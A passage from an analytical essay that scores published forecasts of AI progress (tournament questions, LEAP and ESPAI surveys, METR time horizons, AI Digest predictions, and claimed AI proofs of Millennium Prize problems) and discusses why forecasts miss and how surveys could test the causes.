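independent events. Suppose a survey gives each of 40 milestones a 30 percent chance. If they are independent, the share reached will usually be within 14 points of 30 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, the 40 milestones are worth about three independent ones, and a perfectly calibrated panel could easily see 5 percent of them reached, or 55 percent. Adding milestones hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 3.3 here.

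### Scoring one forecast

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, forecasters with strong records had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6 percent. The table scores these forecasts by the Brier and logarithmic rules, where a lower loss is better.

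| Stated chance | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Brier loss if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Both groups score far worse than a forecast of 50 percent would have. Their Brier scores are close, but the logarithmic loss shows a larger advantage for the experts, who thought the event nearly four times as likely as the other group did. A large loss doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, since a person who gives a 2.3 percent chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. It is more worrying when the errors are all in the same direction.

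### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

In the tournament they did, at least for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the chances they gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred:

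| Outcome | Forecasters with strong records | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance that a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated group's figures should average about 50 percent in the long run. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would average as low as the 9.7 percent of the forecasters with strong records about one time in a thousand, and as low as the experts' 24.6 percent about one time in 25. If all four depended on the same advance in language models, they would amount to one outcome, and the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances are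 probably somewhere in between. The forecasters very likely expected too little progress, but the evidence that the experts did too is weaker.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among the forecasters with strong records and $3.50 among the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The experts expected faster progress than the other group in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

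Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules suit questions about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, which supports publishing a group forecast.

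### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

LEAP has a shorter record. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panel forecast the best score by any model on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. The institute says the question will therefore resolve at 33 percent or higher.

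A reader of the institute's article pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The forecast of 14 percent was equivalent to about two problems, so the miss of 19 percentage points, which sounds large, was only about three problems. Luck could also have helped, since a model with a 20 percent chance on each problem would solve at least five about one time in six. The question is also about the best score of any model, so every new model is another chance of a lucky result. Respondents should have allowed for this, so their forecast was still too low.

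LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon has not resolved yet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation estimates how long each software task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to an AI's chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI an 80 percent chance of success. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest such horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

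On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These are 50 percent horizons, which are longer than 80 percent ones, so the 27 hours is not directly comparable with the 3.4 hours. But METR has found that both kinds follow very similar trends. At the reported pace, an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in early May would pass 3.4 hours within about two weeks and 10 hours by late November, so the experts' median is very probably too low.

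The outcome is itself an estimate. METR (2026) reports that the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in both directions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. LEAP forecasters are in effect predicting METR's published number, including its errors. Given this uncertainty, the difference between a forecast of 3 hours and one of 4 means little.

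A correct forecast of this number could also mislead readers who take it as a prediction about ordinary office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a projected 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The ratios Naam gives imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. LEAP's question concerns METR's tasks, so these figures don't affect how it resolves.

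A forecast of the same measure by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, shows the danger of judging a forecast early. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon at the end of the year with a median of 24 hours, a 20% quantile of 15 hours and an 80% quantile of 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, and another month at the same pace would leave it inside the original range. The comparison isn't exact because the newer tasks are harder, but on this evidence the January forecast was good and the correction went too far.

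### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by each of several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report a median probability of 60 percent for 2040.

The first solution came within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*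 (Zvi, 2026) reports that volunteers who maintain the proof checker Lean and its library verified the proof.

We can't tell from the 60 percent figure how badly this surprised the panel, because it doesn't show how much of the probability fell in the first year. If the experts thought the chance was the same in every year up to 2040, they gave about 6 percent to the first twelve months. Their answers for the earlier dates are a better guide to their expectations. The 2040 forecast will score fairly well, with a Brier loss of only 0.16 for a yes, but scoring a distant deadline on its own hides an error of more than a decade in the timing.

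The institute also has to decide that the event happened. Because Alpöge took part in the Riemann proof, LEAP's five specialists may have to vote on how much AI contributed. In early December 2026 nobody had claimed either prize, and OpenAI had said it would not seek one. The question can still resolve yes, because LEAP's criteria require the Clay Mathematics Institute to report a solution, not to award a prize. With fourteen years left, the 2040 question will almost certainly resolve yes, but the same proofs could come too late for a question with a deadline this December.

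The forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter question, which requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035 (Metaculus, 2024). The Riemann proof had a human co-author, so it seems not to qualify. The Navier-Stokes case is harder to judge, since several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. The proofs can therefore make LEAP's forecast look far too slow without resolving the Metaculus question.

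### Three ESPAI milestones

Researchers in the 2023 ESPAI expected mathematics to take even longer. Their forecasts, as combined by Grace and colleagues, gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, only after more than twenty years, but AI reached that milestone in three.

The same survey gave each of two programming tasks at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2028. AI can very likely already do the first, which is to download and fine-tune a large language model without human help. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, includes fine-tuning the language model GPT-2, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system averaged 1.13 on five of the seven, where 1 is the level of a human expert. The second task, building a payment-processing website from scratch, is probably within reach too. By March 2026, Cotra could point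 to agents that had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take people weeks or months, and ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year. However, ESPAI has no judge to confirm that either task is feasible.

All three milestones came before their 50 percent dates, but this is only weak evidence about the forecasts' calibration. A milestone with an even chance of arriving by 2028 will quite often arrive by 2026. More importantly, anyone who looks only at milestones AI has already reached will find the early ones and miss the tasks that the survey expected by now but AI still can't do.

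A fair check would start with a date, such as the end of 2028. Analysts would take the survey's probability that each of its 39 tasks would be feasible by then, and judges would decide whether each one was. If the probabilities added up to 20, about 20 tasks should be feasible. The actual count could still differ widely from 20 because the outcomes are correlated, but judging every task would prevent anyone from choosing cases after seeing the results.

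### A survey that was often close

Forecasts of AI have not always been too slow. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict the end of that year. They were mostly followers of the site, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and they could add an 80 percent range to each forecast if they wished. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, published the results:

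| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that included the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
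| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Respondents overestimated public concern and progress on SWE-bench Verified, and underestimated revenue and progress on Cybench. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upward from 66.3 percent after publication, so the 86 percent in that row may refer to the older figure.

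Together, about 77 percent of the 906 ranges included the result, close to the intended 80 percent. The ranges concern only seven outcomes, so the uncertainty is greater than it would be for 906 independent tests, which would have a margin of error under three points. Leaving out revenue raises the share to 80 percent, and another surprise as large would have lowered it to 75. The respondents look reasonably calibrated, but one year of results can't support a much stronger conclusion.

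Respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. If the decisions were independent and the probabilities were correct, this would happen about 12 percent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the forecasts.

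The combined median forecast for the best FrontierMath score, 40 percent, was nearly perfect because two errors largely cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running, and the best score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterward was about 10 percent too high.

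### Why a forecast was wrong

The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low, and an outdated baseline may have contributed. The survey displayed a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast is 3.4 times the displayed figure. If respondents multiplied that figure to get their forecasts, the correct baseline would have led them to about $22 billion. The old number would then explain nearly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale, and the rest would come from revenue growing 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold. If they chose $16 billion because it sounded plausible, a better baseline would have changed nothing. The forecast and the outcome are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show which is correct.

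LEAP's time-horizon forecast has the same ambiguity. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. The experts may have believed that the old trend would continue, or perhaps they had no firm view and multiplied the number the survey showed them. Applying the same growth to METR's May figure gives 7 hours. The institute could test this by comparing panelists who answered before 8 May with those who answered after, but people who reply late may differ in other ways.

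Question format and lack of effort may also have contributed to the errors. People who forecast a score for a fixed date may answer differently from people who forecast a date for a fixed score, and respondents who gain nothing from accuracy may not look up recent results. In the tournament, the same participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. This is a little evidence against a general bias, since a format or weak incentive that always makes progress look slow couldn't explain both errors by itself. Wrong beliefs about each field would fit the results better, but so would misleading baselines on particular questions.

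To separate these causes, organisers have to vary them at random and then wait for the outcome. In the time-horizon question, they could show METR's latest figure to a random half of the panel. In a second, independent split, they could ask half the panel to forecast the horizon at a fixed date and the other half to forecast when a fixed horizon will be reached. In a third, they could offer half a bonus for accuracy and the rest a flat fee. With LEAP's 339 experts, each group in a comparison would have about 170 people.

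Suppose the horizon turns out to be 10 hours. If the median forecast was 3.4 hours among people who saw the baseline and 6 hours among those who didn't, the baseline accounts for about half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. If every version gave a median of about 3.4 hours, none of the three features explains the miss, and a wrong belief is the most likely cause. ESPAI already allows such a test for format, because it asked some respondents for years and others for probabilities.

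One outcome isn't enough to choose a survey method. When progress is faster than expected, any change that raises the answers will seem to make a survey more accurate. Raising every median in the AI Digest survey by a third would have made the Cybench forecast almost exactly right and brought the revenue forecast closer to the actual figure, but it would have spoiled the FrontierMath forecast and made those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern worse. Organisers should test each version of a survey on many questions, including some on which progress may well be slower than expected.
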